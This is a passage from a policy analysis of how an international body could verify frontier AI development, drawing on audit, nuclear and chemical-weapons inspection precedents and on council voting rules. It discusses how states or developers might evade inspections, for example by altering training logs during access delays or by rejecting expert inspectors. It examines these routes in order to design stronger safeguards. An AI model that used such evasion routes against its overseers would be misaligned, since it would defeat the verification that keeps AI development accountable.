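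Congress then raised T. Under the Holding Foreign Companies Accountable Act of 2020, a company's shares would be banned from trading on American markets if the PCAOB determined for three years in a row that a foreign government was preventing it from inspecting the company's auditor. The PCAOB made its first determination against China in December 2021. It named 35 audit firms in mainland China and 28 in Hong Kong, according to Linklaters' *China provides complete access to PCAOB to inspect audit firms*. Davis Polk's *U.S. and Chinese regulators made progress on PCAOB oversight* (2022) reports that 15 of these firms had more than 160 listed clients, worth about $1.5 trillion in total. The trading ban could have begun in 2024.

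The PCAOB's *FACT SHEET* (2022) sets out the three main terms of the agreement China signed in August 2022. The PCAOB alone would choose which firms, audits and possible violations to examine, without consulting Chinese officials. Its inspectors would see complete working papers and could keep what they needed. They could also interview anyone who had worked on the audits.

Other terms reduced China's risk. Davis Polk explains that the PCAOB expected its staff to view restricted data, such as personal information, without taking copies. Requests for documents would go through China's securities regulator, and Chinese officials would take part in interviews. China was also revising its secrecy rules to make listed companies responsible for protecting sensitive information, so a company might remove state secrets before its auditor saw them. Inspectors could then read the auditor's complete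 file without seeing the secrets the company had removed.

The PCAOB tested the agreement at once. Its *FACT SHEET* (December 2022) describes how it sent more than 30 staff to Hong Kong for nine weeks to examine two firms, KPMG Huazhen from the mainland and PwC Hong Kong. The PCAOB deliberately chose audits of the kind that China had previously withheld, including those of large state-owned companies. The inspectors began with five audits and added three more as they learned about the firms' work, one of them after a firm disclosed new information on the first day. They read thousands of pages and twice asked for large batches of documents to take away, and the Chinese authorities met both deadlines. Yiu reports in *US regulators complete inspection of US-listed Chinese firms’ audit records* that Beijing had never before let audit records leave the mainland for inspection.

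On 15 December 2022 the PCAOB concluded that it had complete access and withdrew its determination. That same month Congress shortened the period before a ban from three years to two, so the threat grew just as China began to comply. PCAOB (2023) reports that inspectors judged the auditors' evidence inadequate in all four audits they examined at KPMG Huazhen and in three of the four at PwC Hong Kong. The two firms audited 40% of the relevant market, and the PCAOB expected its inspections to cover 99% by the end of 2023.

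The inspections have continued and are still disputed. In PCAOB's *Financial Statement Auditors*, a speech from the fourth year of inspections, a board member said that inspectors had reported critical findings at every firm. About 70 companies based in mainland China had listed in the United States so far that year, and most used auditors outside China. The newly opened audit firms may therefore have been much less involved in the new listings than in the older ones.

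Some American lawmakers doubt that the access is complete. In a 2025 letter, Senator Rick Scott and Representative John Moolenaar complained that the agreement let China control access to auditors and withhold some kinds of information (Office of Senator Rick Scott, 2025). The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which oversees the PCAOB, had said that the agreement "does not allow withholding or redaction" for any reason. Outsiders could not easily settle the dispute because the two governments did not publish the text when they signed it. In February 2026 the SEC's chairman, Paul Atkins, told senators that new PCAOB members would look into suspicions that China was gaming the agreement (Roland, 2026, *US SEC’s Atkins says PCAOB members to review China compliance*). That October the PCAOB's chairman, Demetrios Logothetis, watched inspections in Shanghai and met Chinese regulators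 in Beijing. It was the first visit to the mainland by a head of the board, according to Caixin's *PCAOB在上海进行审计检查 主席现场观摩* (2026), and the American side insisted that it would not lower its standards there.

The case is strong evidence that a rival government will open private records if the penalty for refusing is severe enough. The PCAOB had wanted the same kind of access for years and obtained it within two years of the new law. Erica Williams, its chair at the time, said that only the leverage from Congress had made this possible. A regulator has reason to praise a law that strengthened it, but the failed trial of 2016 supports her claim. It also helped that Congress fixed the penalty and the timetable in advance, and that the PCAOB could restart the process at any time if China obstructed it again. An AI body could choose its test cases as the PCAOB did, by asking first for the sort of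 model that State A had refused to show.

The precedent is weaker for the most valuable secrets. In August 2022, two weeks before the agreement, five large state-owned Chinese companies announced that they would leave the New York Stock Exchange. A company can still leave a market to avoid opening its files, and an AI developer might do the same to protect its best model. Audit papers are also worth much less to a thief than model weights. The pressure worked because Chinese companies wanted American investors' money. China could not put the same pressure on OpenAI or Anthropic, which do not offer their own services there.

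### Waiting for others to ratify

A treaty's entry-into-force rule sets out which states must ratify it before it binds anyone, so the rule can keep one state from being bound before another. The Chemical Weapons Convention required ratification by any 65 states. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 requires ratification by 44 named states, all of which had nuclear power reactors or research reactors and took part in the final negotiations.

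The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty opened for signature in 1996 and is still not in force, although nearly 180 states have ratified it. China, Egypt, Iran, Israel and the United States have signed but not ratified, and India, North Korea and Pakistan have not signed. Russia ratified in 2000 but withdrew its ratification in 2023. The treaty's organisation has nevertheless built more than 300 monitoring stations, which detected all six of North Korea's nuclear tests, but it cannot send inspectors to a suspicious site until the treaty takes effect. An AI treaty in the same position would suffer more from the lack of inspections, because remote monitoring might detect a large data centre but could not read a training log.

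Each state whose ratification is required can block a treaty from taking effect. If 44 states each had a 95% chance of ratifying, and decided independently, the chance that all would ratify would be only about 10%. For two states it would be about 90%. In reality a government may refuse because a rival has refused, but the arithmetic still favours requiring very few states. For an AI treaty, that probably means only the United States and China.

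The founders could set a threshold for entry into force instead of naming the states that must join. The Montreal Protocol required 11 ratifications from states that together accounted for at least two-thirds of the world's consumption of the chemicals it controlled. An AI treaty could use shares of advanced computing power in the same way, though any state with more than a third of it could block the treaty from taking effect. The 1967 treaty that bans nuclear weapons in Latin America set demanding conditions for entry into force but allowed each state to waive them for itself, so willing states could begin without the rest. State A would be unlikely to waive a condition that State B must join, but State A's allies might.

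### Withdrawal, and Iran's restrictions on inspectors

A member can reconsider at any time whether membership serves its interests, and may leave if it no longer does. Most arms treaties allow withdrawal on short notice. A party to the NPT must give three months' notice and explain the extraordinary events that threaten its supreme interests, and the Chemical Weapons Convention requires 90 days' notice. The Montreal Protocol is stricter. A member can give notice only four years after taking on its obligations, and must then wait another year to leave.

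Three months' notice of withdrawal may be shorter than a frontier training run, so a developer could begin a run under inspection and finish it after its state had left. An AI treaty could require a year's notice, preserve inspection rights over any model that another member had already questioned, and make the departing state return chips it had received as a membership benefit. However, governments will be more cautious about joining if they cannot leave quickly.

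Even a well-drafted withdrawal clause does not help if a state restricts inspectors' access while remaining a member, as North Korea did before it left and Iran has done more recently. After the United States left the Iran nuclear deal, Iran ended the additional inspections it had accepted under the deal. On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's board found Iran in breach of its safeguards obligations. Israel attacked Iran the next day, and on 22 June the United States bombed three of Iran's main nuclear sites, Fordow, Natanz and Isfahan. In early July a new Iranian law suspended cooperation with the agency and made inspections depend on the approval of Iran's Supreme National Security Council, and the inspectors left within days.

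A few inspectors returned in August to watch workers refuel a power reactor. In September Iran and the IAEA agreed in Cairo on steps towards resuming inspections. Iran declared the agreement void in November, after European governments had triggered the return of UN sanctions and the agency's board had demanded more information. The agency's director general, Rafael Grossi, said in January 2026 that inspectors had visited the 13 declared facilities that were not attacked, but none of the three that were bombed. The agency could no longer verify the location of about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60%, close to weapons grade. Iran had not left the NPT or the agency, and its safeguards agreement gave it no right to suspend inspections.

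The model helps explain why. Iranian officials accused the agency of helping Iran's enemies, and whether or not that was true, a report on where the uranium was could now guide the next attack. This made L far larger than it had been when Iran accepted inspection. T had also shrunk considerably, because governments had already restored the sanctions and could no longer threaten to do so. They could only offer to lift them in return for access.

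An AI treaty should have penalties that rise in steps, so that a state still has something to lose after the first one. A state could lose one benefit for each inspection it misses, and regain it by admitting the inspectors. Members would also need to agree never to use inspection findings for attacks, including cyberattacks. That promise would be hard to verify, and a member might reasonably doubt it during a crisis.

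### What could persuade the leading AI states

Access to advanced chips is the most obvious inducement to join an AI body, because few companies can make them. Belfield counts one to three companies at many steps of the supply chain, compared with 6 to 59 manufacturers for each of the goods that the Nuclear Suppliers Group controls. Governments could also let domestic developers accumulate large numbers of chips only if they accepted oversight. Belfield acknowledges that the plan depends on frontier training still needing enormous computing power. The threat to withhold chips would be weaker if better methods let developers train dangerous models with far fewer chips or spread the training over many small sites.

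Companies in a few countries control the chip supply chain. American companies such as Nvidia design most of the leading chips, TSMC makes them mainly in Taiwan, and the most advanced production needs machines from ASML in the Netherlands. South Korean companies supply much of the specialised memory. This gives some smaller states potential leverage even over the United States, but they would hesitate to use it. ASML relies on American components, and Taiwan and South Korea rely on American military support, so Washington could retaliate against any of them.

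Access to models is the inducement most like civil nuclear assistance. A member might receive the best models early, or computing time to run them, which would matter most to countries without developers of their own. But developers and, increasingly, their home governments control this access, as the White House showed when it began choosing early users. The body could promise access only with their agreement. Openly published models also weaken the inducement, because a country that can download a nearly equivalent model for free will not accept much inspection in return for a better one.

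Many more states control markets. The EU already makes foreign developers answer questions about models they sell there, and a larger group of countries could refuse to buy models from states that had not joined. Drawing on the Montreal Protocol, they could exempt developers that accept equivalent inspection, which would reward a willing company in an unwilling state. Customers would bear much of the burden, as they would if a certification body failed the United States, but countries could reduce it by applying the rule only to new contracts and giving existing users years to switch.

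All these measures are weakest against the United States, which has its own models and opposes any new AI body. China makes its own chips, though less advanced ones, and has a large home market, so threatening to exclude it would also have limited effect. If outsiders can change only T, and can barely change it for these two countries, the objection seems to rule out a body that includes either.

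The chemical manufacturers' fear of losing exports suggests that other governments can sometimes press a leading state more easily through its own companies. American AI developers might also lobby for a treaty if enough foreign governments asked for internationally verified models, particularly if the developers already faced different inspections in Europe, Britain and California and preferred a single one. This is more plausible than pressing Washington directly, but it would take years of coordinated buying by those governments. A developer that expected inspection to reveal something embarrassing would lobby against the treaty.

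The other terms are more promising for the two leading states. Each can give the other evidence about its own developers that no third country can provide, which raises G without threats. Joint work on trusted computers and narrow questions would lower p, and using records that developers already keep would lower K. A state that is far ahead may still see little to gain from inspecting its rival's laboratories. It would have more reason to join if it expected its lead to shrink, because its rival would then have models worth inspecting and might no longer accept the same conditions.

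## Who orders an inspection and who carries it out

States may join a verification body and accept its inspections but never receive the one that matters, because someone has to order it. The secretariat, the body's permanent staff, can usually schedule routine inspections itself. When one state suspects another, a council of member states often decides whether to inspect. The council's membership and voting rules can then determine whether inspectors ever open the training logs.

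### Seats for the most advanced states

The IAEA's Board of Governors has 35 members, about a fifth of the agency's membership. Each year the outgoing board designates the ten members most advanced in nuclear technology. If any of eight regions has no country among the ten, the board also designates that region's most advanced member. These designations usually fill 13 seats. The General Conference elects the other 22 for two-year terms.

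The Statute does not define "most advanced", so political considerations can affect the choice. In 1977 the board designated Egypt as Africa's most advanced member in place of South Africa, which was well ahead in nuclear technology but isolated because of apartheid. The Statute as printed in Gesetzblatt der DDR (1974), East Germany's law gazette, reserves nine seats for the most advanced members, and a tenth was added after China joined in 1984. *A Negotiating History of the Composition of the IAEA Board of Governors* (2026), from the Vienna research centre VCDNP, discusses the "arealess" states, which belong to none of the eight regions and so have no group to put them forward.

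The OPCW's Executive Council has 41 members, who serve two-year terms. The chemical convention's *Article VIII The Organization* gives each region a fixed number of seats and reserves 16 of the 41, "as a rule", for the states with the largest chemical industries. Of the reserved seats, five go to the group that covers Western Europe and the United States, four to Asia, three each to Africa and Latin America, and one to Eastern Europe.

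An AI body with the IAEA's rule would certainly seat the United States and China, but it would be hard to decide which states should get the other eight places. A ranking by developers would favour Britain, France and Canada, while a ranking by computing power might favour states that host large data centres for foreign companies. The chemical weapons treaty's rule would reserve several places for African and Latin American states that have no frontier developer. Under either rule, each state has one vote, so the United States and China would have two votes out of 35 or 41 despite having most of the leading developers. They would probably care more about the voting rule than about their seats.

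### Votes to stop and votes to start

A challenge inspection under the Chemical Weapons Convention goes ahead unless three-quarters of all Executive Council members vote to stop it, according to *Article IX Consultations, Cooperation and Fact-Finding*. The council has 41 members, so stopping an inspection takes 31 votes. Members have 12 hours to decide, and can stop the inspection only if they consider the request frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the convention. The state that requested the inspection and the state to be inspected cannot take part in the decision. If both have seats on the council, 31 of the other 39 members must vote to stop the inspection, so it goes ahead if any nine of them do not.

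The *Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty* (1996) has the opposite rule. An inspection needs at least 30 votes in favour from a council of 51, within 96 hours of the request, so 22 members can block it by withholding their votes. The accuser and the accused cannot vote here either, so if both have seats, 20 other members are enough. China and the United States, the two countries that matter most for AI, settled on 30 as a compromise. China had pressed for two-thirds (34 votes) instead of a simple majority (26), and the United States accepted 30 to win its support. No council has used the rule, because the treaty is not in force.

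Abstentions help the accuser under the chemical rule and the accused under the test-ban rule. This matters because governments that depend on both sides often abstain. When the IAEA's board found Iran in breach of its obligations in June 2025, 19 members voted in favour, three voted against, 11 abstained and two did not vote. The resolution passed because the board decides most questions by a majority of those present and voting. Under the test-ban treaty's proportion, it would have needed 21 votes and failed, even though only three members opposed it. The vote was on a finding rather than an inspection, but a dispute between the United States and China would probably produce at least as many abstentions.

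The best argument for requiring votes in favour is that it prevents harassment. Otherwise, a rival could make repeated accusations to study a developer's methods. But penalties can also discourage this. Under the test-ban treaty, the council can make a state pay for an abusive request, suspend its right to make more, or suspend its right to sit on the council. The treaty also makes an inspection easier to continue than to start. Inspectors must submit a progress report within 25 days of approval, and they then continue unless a majority of all council members votes to stop them.

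### Why nobody has requested a challenge inspection

No state has ever requested a challenge inspection under the Chemical Weapons Convention, so the treaty's Executive Council has never had to vote on one. Making these inspections easy to approve was evidently not enough to get states to request them.

The United States has publicly accused Russia, Iran and Syria of violating the convention without requesting a challenge inspection of any of them. Deterrence therefore cannot be the whole explanation for the lack of challenges, although some supporters believe that the threat alone deters cheating, and it may deter some.

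Others emphasise the risk that a requested inspection fails. The accuser may have to reveal secret intelligence to justify its request. Inspectors can arrive 12 hours after the accused state hears of the request, but the state can then keep them out of the site for up to 108 hours, and managed access can limit what they see inside. If they find nothing, a guilty state can say that the OPCW has cleared it. The OPCW's council can also consider making the accuser pay if the request was abusive.

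Requesting a challenge inspection also carries diplomatic risk. Several governments regard it as a last resort after long consultations, and the accused state could retaliate with a request of its own. The longer states go without requesting one, the more hostile the first request will look. States can also take gentler steps, such as demanding an explanation, which the other state must give within 10 days, or inviting OPCW experts to their own territory, as Britain did after the nerve agent attack in Salisbury in 2018.

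The risk of failure and the diplomatic damage explain the record best, since they would discourage even a state confident of its evidence. Both would be serious in AI. State B doubts State A's developer but has no proof, and 108 hours is plenty of time to alter logs unless the developer has already lodged fingerprints of them. This strengthens the case for routinely inspecting every declared frontier model. Challenge inspections would still be necessary for training runs that a developer had not declared.

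### Choosing and refusing inspectors

The chemical and test-ban treaties both require the Director-General, who heads the secretariat, to recruit staff for their competence and integrity and from as many regions as possible. Staff may not take instructions from any government, and only citizens of member states can serve. That last rule would weaken an AI body that the United States had not joined, because the body could not hire American experts, even ones who had moved abroad. The European Commission's scientific panel on AI is less strict and reserves most, but not all, of its places for Europeans.

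A state can refuse individual inspectors, but the chemical convention limits when. The OPCW sends members a list of inspectors' names, and each state has 30 days to reject any of them. A state can also reject inspectors later, but it cannot remove anyone from the team for an inspection the OPCW has already announced. Under the *Protocol to the Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*, states also accept a list in advance, and they must issue visas to the listed inspectors within 48 hours. Nationals of the accusing or accused state cannot be on the team. The accusing state may send an observer if the accused state agrees, and the inspectors' report must record any refusal.

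IAEA inspectors have less protection, because a state can withdraw its approval of them at any time. In September 2023 Iran withdrew its approval of several inspectors who, according to the agency, made up about a third of its most experienced group there. A state with something to hide in its training logs could similarly reject the few inspectors who knew how to read reward settings. An AI treaty should therefore fix the list of inspectors in advance and limit how many a state can remove.

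Inspectors also have legal protection similar to diplomats'. The host state cannot arrest them or search their papers, so a hostile government cannot end an inspection by inventing a charge. In AI inspections, the same immunity could help a spy, since an inspector's laptop might hold a developer's most valuable secrets. The treaty could protect the person and the written notes but let the host check every electronic device when inspectors leave. Secrecy agreements like those OPCW staff sign would help less, because a government that had recruited an inspector as a spy would not care if the inspector broke one.

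### What the secretariat can do without a vote

When a state requests a challenge inspection, the OPCW's Director-General checks that the paperwork is complete, notifies the accused state, sends a team and writes the team's instructions. The OPCW's council follows the case, but its discussions are not allowed to delay the inspectors. The Director-General of the test-ban treaty organization can ask the accused state for an explanation and prepare a team, but cannot send the team until 30 members of its council have voted in favour.

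Only a state can request such an inspection, so neither official can start one on the staff's suspicions alone. The IAEA's director general, however, can ask for a special inspection based on what inspectors have found. The director general did so in North Korea in 1993, after samples failed to match the country's declaration, and the board backed the request. An AI secretariat would benefit from the same power. If a developer's logs did not match their fingerprints, the staff could ask for access without waiting for another government to risk a dispute by requesting an inspection.

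### Syria and Russia at the OPCW

The OPCW's investigations in Syria show how members can decide which questions inspectors may answer. In 2014 the Director-General set up a mission that could establish whether chemical weapons had been used there, but not who had used them. A joint investigation with the United Nations did name those responsible, until Russia vetoed its renewal in 2017. In June 2018, OPCW members voted 82 to 24 to let the secretariat identify attackers itself. The secretariat's new team concluded in 2020 that the Syrian air force had carried out three attacks in 2017.

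In July 2020 the Executive Council of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) gave Syria 90 days to declare its remaining chemical weapons. The vote was 29 to 3, with nine abstentions. Such decisions need two-thirds of all 41 members, or 28 votes, so the motion would have failed if two of its supporters had abstained, even though only three members opposed it. Syria missed the deadline, and in April 2021 the conference of all OPCW members voted 87 to 15 to suspend its right to vote and to sit on the council.

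Members' politics affected whether anyone could assign blame and how governments received the results, but members did not vote on what the samples contained. In 2019 the OPCW reported reasonable grounds to believe that attackers had used a toxic chemical, probably chlorine, in Douma the year before. Two former inspectors disputed the finding, internal documents leaked, and Russia used the disagreement to attack the whole investigation. An OPCW inquiry found that the two had breached confidentiality. The test-ban treaty allows inspectors to attach differing observations to their report. An AI body should allow this too, because experts will often disagree about what a model's behaviour means, and recording a dissent in the report does less damage than having it leak.

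The suspension did not get inspectors into Syria's hidden sites. Their access improved only after Bashar al-Assad's government fell in December 2024 and the new authorities invited them in.

Russia stood for re-election to the council in November 2023 and lost its seat when members chose Poland, Lithuania and Ukraine for the Eastern European places. Wasil mentions the loss alongside the American accusation that Russian forces had used chemical weapons in Ukraine, but that accusation came in May 2024, so the vote cannot have been a response to it. One place is reserved "as a rule" for the state with the largest chemical industry in the region, which is Russia, but members still did not re-elect it. Russia remains a member of the OPCW with the same duty to accept inspections, because the convention does not allow the OPCW to expel anyone.

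The OPCW has since sent experts to Ukraine at Ukraine's request. In November 2024 it reported that samples from the front line contained CS, a riot-control gas that the convention bans as a method of warfare, but it had no mandate to say who had used it.

The United States and China would notice that other members had voted a great power off the council, and would probably demand permanent seats on an AI council. Granting those seats to secure their membership would be reasonable if the seats carried no veto and neither state could vote on its own case.

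### What AI treaty drafts propose

Draft AI treaties borrow from the Chemical Weapons Convention but do not always keep its voting rule. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), which proposes a worldwide halt to dangerous AI development, takes some of its principles from the convention. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a draft from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, models its challenge inspections on the convention's but requires a vote to approve an inspection rather than a vote to stop one. Its Executive Council would begin with only the United States and China, and both would have to agree to an inspection. The draft does not exclude the accused country from the decision, so either country could block an inspection of itself.

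If the council approved an inspection, the host would have to grant access within 24 hours. Both the accuser and the accused would have to approve the inspectors, and no country would receive more than 20 challenge inspections a year.

The draft gives its technical staff much more power over declared training. A state would have to report any training run of more than 10<sup>22</sup> computing operations in advance, and let the staff examine all the code and data. American and Chinese inspectors would both have to approve the run. The staff could ask for saved versions of the model, and could order a pause if it showed worrying abilities or behaviour. The draft bans new runs above 10<sup>24</sup> operations unless the staff authorise an exception, so it would generally stop developers from training new frontier models. The head of the staff could also tighten some limits for 30 days without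 a vote. But either the United States or China could veto the staff's decisions, so if State A were one of them, it could still protect its developer.

Scher and colleagues defend the small council by arguing that fewer decision-makers can change the rules faster and that the two powers would dominate any agreement anyway. Both points are fair. Blocking an inspection would also be risky, because the draft lets members act against a state on credible evidence that it is trying to build superintelligence, with measures up to sabotage and military strikes. But such measures are a dangerous substitute for an inspection, which might show that there is no need to act. The draft could instead bar the accused from voting. On a council of two, each country could then order inspections of the other, and the limit of 20 a year would be the main protection against abuse.

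### State A's fifteen seats

Suppose State A and its allies together hold 15 seats on an AI body's council, and State B also has a seat. State B requests an inspection of the disputed model, and all of State A's allies oppose it. The table also gives the result if State A's side held 21 seats.

| Rule | With 15 seats | With 21 seats |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical: 31 of 41 votes to stop | Goes ahead unless 17 other members join the 14 allies | Goes ahead unless 11 other members join the 20 allies |
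| Test ban: 30 of 51 votes to start | Needs 30 of the other 35 votes, so six abstentions block it | Blocked, because only 29 other votes remain |
| Institute's draft: both members of a council of two must agree | State A, if it is one of the two, blocks it alone | The same |

Many of the uncommitted governments would buy State A's models or rely on its protection, and would prefer not to take sides. Under the test-ban rule, six of them could stop the inspection by abstaining. Under the chemical rule, State A would have to persuade 17 governments within 12 hours to declare the request frivolous, abusive or outside the treaty. That would be difficult when State B had named a specific model and a specific claim about its training.

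Under the chemical rule, inspectors would therefore probably be sent. They would come from a list that State A had accepted before the dispute began, and none would be from State A or State B. They would ask to query the model and read the training logs and evaluation records. State A's law would still have to make the developer comply, and American courts would require probable cause for an inspection that began with an accusation.

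State B might also choose not to make the request if it feared a counter-challenge or did not want to reveal how it came to doubt the developer. The question would then reach the council only if the body's staff had the right to raise it.
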